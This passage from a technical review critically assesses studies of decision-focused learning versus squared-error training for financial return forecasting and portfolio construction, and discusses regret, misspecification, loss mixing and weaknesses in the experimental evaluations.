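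The bound is also loose for weak signals because it scales with the largest possible return, say 10% in a day. If a signal has a correlation of 0.03 with returns and daily volatility is 1%, the sign rule earns about 0.024% a day. Ignoring all constants, the bound after n days is 10%/√n, which takes roughly 690 years of daily data to fall to that level.

### The tests of PG losses

Gupta and Huang's simplest experiment shows how much harm misspecification can do. In a version translated into returns, a signal x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. The expected return rises from -2 at x = 0 to 0.2 at x = 0.55 and then stays at 0.2. The trader can buy or stay out, so the right rule is to buy when x is above 0.5.

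A straight line that crosses zero at 0.5 can give the correct decision every time. But even with unlimited data, the least-squares line is about -0.84 + 0.74x, which crosses zero at 1.14. It fits the steep losses at low x but misses many small gains, and by the author's calculation it loses 42% of the available profit.

In the experiment, the excess regret of the PG losses vanished as the sample grew, but the excess regret of MSE, SPO+ and the other surrogates did not. Misspecification hurt the performance of SPO+ almost as much as that of MSE, and more skewed noise made SPO+ perform worse. When Gupta and Huang made the true relation a straight line, every method had a relative regret below 0.6% with only 20 examples.

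Another experiment tested routes through a 5 × 5 grid. With randomly generated costs, the PG losses did about as well as the convex surrogates, so local minima don't seem to have been a serious problem. The PG losses did clearly better when the grid contained two hidden good routes and the forecaster had to choose between them. In that case, h hardly mattered. With 800 examples and normal noise, regret stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% as h went from 0.001 to 0.434.

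These comparisons somewhat favored the PG losses. Training with them started from a finished SPO+ model, and Gupta and Huang tuned h on 200 validation examples but used the software's recommended settings for the other surrogates. The signal was also strong. By the author's calculation, a perfect forecaster's predictions in the simplest experiment would have a correlation with returns of about 0.76 when the true relation was bent and about 0.98 when it was a straight line.

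The one test on market data used monthly returns of 12 US industry portfolios. The PG losses again did best, although every method had large regret. However, each example was a random month from the same ten years, with the previous month's returns plus artificial noise as inputs. The 10,000 test examples came from only about 120 months, so they repeat months from the training data, and the result is weak evidence of how well the methods would forecast future returns.

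### Why squared error can learn faster

Training for accuracy does better, however, when the model class contains the true model. Gupta and Huang summarise a result by Hu, Kallus and Mao, who showed that regret then falls faster for a forecaster trained on MSE than for one trained directly on the decision loss.

The convergence rates for maximum score suggest why. Direct training on profit relies mostly on the examples near the threshold, and its error in locating the threshold is of order n^(-1/3). Squared error also uses the examples far from the threshold. If the true relation is linear, those examples help estimate the whole line, including where it crosses zero, and the error is of order n^(-1/2).

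As in the section on maximum score, lost profit grows with the square of this error, so the regret is of order 1/n for MSE and n^(-2/3) for direct training on profit. With 10,000 examples and all constants set to 1, these are 0.0001 and 0.0022. (This is the author's sketch, not the proof by Hu, Kallus and Mao. The slower 1/√n bound for PG losses is a worst case.)

The same distant examples bias the fit when the model is wrong. In Gupta and Huang's experiment, the steep losses at low x pulled the fitted line away from the threshold. Training on the decision ignores these examples, which loses information if a line is the right model but removes a bias if it isn't.

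### What this means for weak signals

Financial models are almost always misspecified, which seems to favour training for the decision. But because financial signals are weak, data is also scarce relative to the noise, which favours training with MSE.

Suppose the expected return is proportional to a normally distributed signal, the signal's correlation with daily returns is 0.03, and a trader fits a line by least squares. The author calculates that with ten years of data, the fitted line earns on average about 31% less than the true line would. The model is correct, so this shortfall comes entirely from noise. A loss function that needs more data to learn the same line would probably do worse. With ten times as much data, the shortfall from noise drops to about 2%, and any bias from a wrong model would matter far more.

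Decision training is most promising when the model is simple and the sample is large, for example when a developer pools intraday returns from many stocks. For daily returns on one asset, MSE is hard to beat even if the model is somewhat wrong. The sample size above which decision training beats MSE depends on how wrong the model is, which is hard to measure in noisy data.

### Smoothing the optimiser is not enough

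Developers can also smooth the optimiser with a quadratic penalty and train on the resulting regret, but Mandi and colleagues (2025) found that this regret is still flat over large regions.

In one simulation, the optimiser chose one item from up to 100, with whole-number values. With any smoothing penalty below 1, the regret had no gradient, because the gap between the best two forecasts was always at least 1. A stronger penalty created a gradient but changed the decision. At a penalty of 2, about 31% of the holding moved away from the item the unsmoothed optimiser would have picked.

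A surrogate avoids this dilemma because part of its gradient doesn't depend on how the portfolio responds to the forecast. Besides SPO+, Mandi and colleagues used a contrastive loss, which for returns is

(r·w*(r) - r·w*(f)) + (f·w*(f) - f·w*(r))

The first bracket is the actual regret. The second is how much better the chosen portfolio looks under the forecasts than the portfolio that was best in hindsight. The second bracket keeps growing as the forecasts become more wrong, so it has a slope where the regret is flat.

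For a single asset, smoothing makes the position grow linearly with the forecast until it reaches full size at ±μ. By the author's calculation, a constant forecaster trained on this loss always buys bet A, and it correctly sells bet B short if μ is below 0.375%. If μ is larger, it buys bet B, because the frequency of rises then outweighs the mean return.

Mandi and colleagues compared the losses on three kinds of problem. The table gives the average regret on new data as a share of the best possible result, using an exact solver for the smoothed problems:

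| Problem | MSE | Smoothed regret | SPO+, smoothed | Contrastive, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, 5 × 5 grid | 45% | 36% | 32% | 31% |
| Shortest path, 10 × 10 grid | 46% | 45% | 37% | 35% |
| Knapsack, 100 items | 23% | 30% | 19% | 18% |
| Knapsack, 200 items | 24% | 32% | 19% | 19% |
| Facility location, 50 customers | 11% | 22% | 9% | 9% |
| Facility location, 100 customers | 12% | 20% | 12% | 9% |

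Training on the smoothed regret did worse than plain MSE in four of the six cases, even though regret was the measure of success. The surrogates matched or beat MSE in all six. With a faster, approximate solver, the smoothed regret did better on the knapsack and facility problems, possibly because the approximation also blurs the flat regions.

None of these tests used market data, and all of them fitted a linear forecaster to a strongly curved relation, the setting where decision training should help most.

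### Adding squared error to the decision loss

Another way to escape the flat regions is to train on a mixture,

α × decision loss + (1 - α) × MSE

as Lee and colleagues did for mean-variance portfolios.

Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, measured how flat the decision loss is. They trained a network for a portfolio problem and, early in training, computed the curvature of the decision loss, the prediction loss and an equal mixture of the two in many directions. Nearly all the curvatures of the decision loss were close to zero. Those of the prediction loss were more spread out, with a few large values, and those of the mixture fell in between.

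On a second problem, dividing up a budget, they found that the prediction and decision gradients often pointed in conflicting directions, and that the prediction gradient was typically 10 to 1,000 times as long. At a ratio of 100, an equal mixture of the two losses follows the prediction loss almost entirely, and α would have to be about 0.99 to give them equal influence.

Their method therefore combines directions instead of losses:

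1. Scale both gradients to length 1.
2. Multiply the prediction direction by a weight and add the decision direction.
3. Give the result a length equal to the geometric mean of the two original lengths.

If the original gradients have lengths 100 and 1, the step has length 10. In one version the weight stays at 1, so the step always bisects the angle between the gradients. In the other the weight decreases during training, so the decision loss increasingly determines the step.

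Jeon and colleagues report lower regret than other methods on three problems. They also prove that the bisecting version converges to a point where no small change improves both losses. This is a weak guarantee for a trader, because the minimum of MSE is also such a point. If the decision gradient is exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero too, so training stops even though the MSE gradient could still change the forecast. An ordinary mixture would keep training in this case.

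### Results by mixing weight

In *Decision-focused Sparse Tangent Portfolio Optimization*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested a mixture on portfolios limited to a few stocks. A network forecasts the next day's returns from the past 100 days. An optimiser finds the portfolio with the highest forecast Sharpe ratio, keeps the most important stocks and optimises again. During training, a steep sigmoid replaces the hard choice of stocks so that gradients can pass through this step.

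The data runs from 2016 to 2025, with the last fifth, about two years, for testing. On the EuroStoxx 50 index, the Sharpe ratios for different mixing weights were:

| Weight on decision loss, α | 5 stocks | 7 stocks | 9 stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (MSE only) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| 1 (decision only) | 1.17 | 1.06 | 0.94 |

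Giving the decision loss some weight helped in every column, but the best weight differed between columns. Results also varied more with the random seed at high α. The standard deviation across five seeds was about 0.015 at α = 0.5 and between 0.08 and 0.15 at α = 0.9 or above.

Market luck is a larger source of uncertainty. The gain in Sharpe ratio from α = 0 to α = 0.5 is about 0.15, but over two years the difference between two strategies' Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 0.3, even if their returns have a correlation of 0.9.

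A good α from one study doesn't carry over to another, because it depends on units. Switching from fractions to percentages multiplies the decision loss here by 100 and MSE by 10,000, so the same α gives MSE 100 times as much relative influence.

The mixture with α = 0.5 beat MSE training in all 12 comparisons across four stock markets when both used the same portfolio method. It won 7 of 12 when the MSE forecasts used the best of three portfolio methods. The largest gain was on South Korea's KOSPI 200, where the Sharpe ratio with 16 stocks rose from 0.89 to 1.96.

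But that portfolio also lost 95% of its value from peak to trough, compared with 78% under MSE, and maximum drawdown was larger under the mixture in 11 of the 12 cases. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio near 2 can lose 95% in two years only if its volatility is extreme, probably well above 100% a year. The results leave out trading costs and cover only companies that stayed in their index for the whole ten years. A trader in 2016 could not have known which companies those would be.

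### Eight forecasters, trained both ways

Hwang and Zohren (2026), in *Signature-Informed Transformer for Asset Allocation*, make a broader claim for decision training. Their model is a Transformer with added features that describe the shape of price paths, and it uses a softmax to convert its outputs into portfolio weights. They train it on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases.

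Hwang and Zohren also trained eight existing forecasters twice, once on prediction error and once on the decision. They tested them on two groups of large US stocks, one of 40 and one of 50, from 2020 to 2024. All eight forecasters had a higher Sharpe ratio in both groups when trained on the decision. Hwang and Zohren conclude that prediction error is the wrong objective.

The tuning was reasonably even in the main comparison, between the paper's own model and the prediction-trained forecasters. Every model went through a grid search on validation data with the same learning rate and stopping rule. The grid had 288 combinations for the paper's model, 96 for a typical forecaster and 576 for the largest. The paper doesn't state whether "best" on the validation data meant the lowest forecast error or the best portfolio. It also doesn't describe how the decision-trained versions of the eight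 forecasters were tuned, or how those versions turned outputs into portfolio weights.

The decision rule is a bigger concern. The prediction-trained forecasters passed their forecasts to an optimiser that minimised CVaR over past returns, subject to a target for the forecast return. If the decision-trained versions used a softmax, as Hwang and Zohren's own model does, the comparison changed both the decision rule and the loss.

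| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 40 stocks | Sharpe ratio, 50 stocks |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR optimiser without a forecaster | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Eight prediction-trained forecasters | 0.25 to 0.49 | 0.25 to 0.53 |
| Equal weights | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Hwang and Zohren's model, trained on average return | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Hwang and Zohren's model, trained on CVaR | 0.67 | 0.77 |

All eight prediction-trained forecasters did better than the CVaR optimiser alone but worse than equal weights, so the forecasts may have been useful and the optimiser poor. A softmax gives nearly equal weights when its inputs are small, so a network that used one could have beaten all eight without having learned anything.

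Something like this may have happened when Hwang and Zohren trained their own model on average return. Its Sharpe ratios are within 0.01 of those for equal weights, and its final wealth is within 0.5% in both groups. This version was also trained for the decision, so its lead over the forecasters probably comes more from diversification than from the loss.

Training on CVaR improved on equal weights by 0.10 and 0.17. The standard error of each difference is about 0.14 if the two strategies' returns have a correlation of 0.95. A fairer test of the loss would feed the MSE forecasts into the same softmax and use the validation data to choose its concentration.
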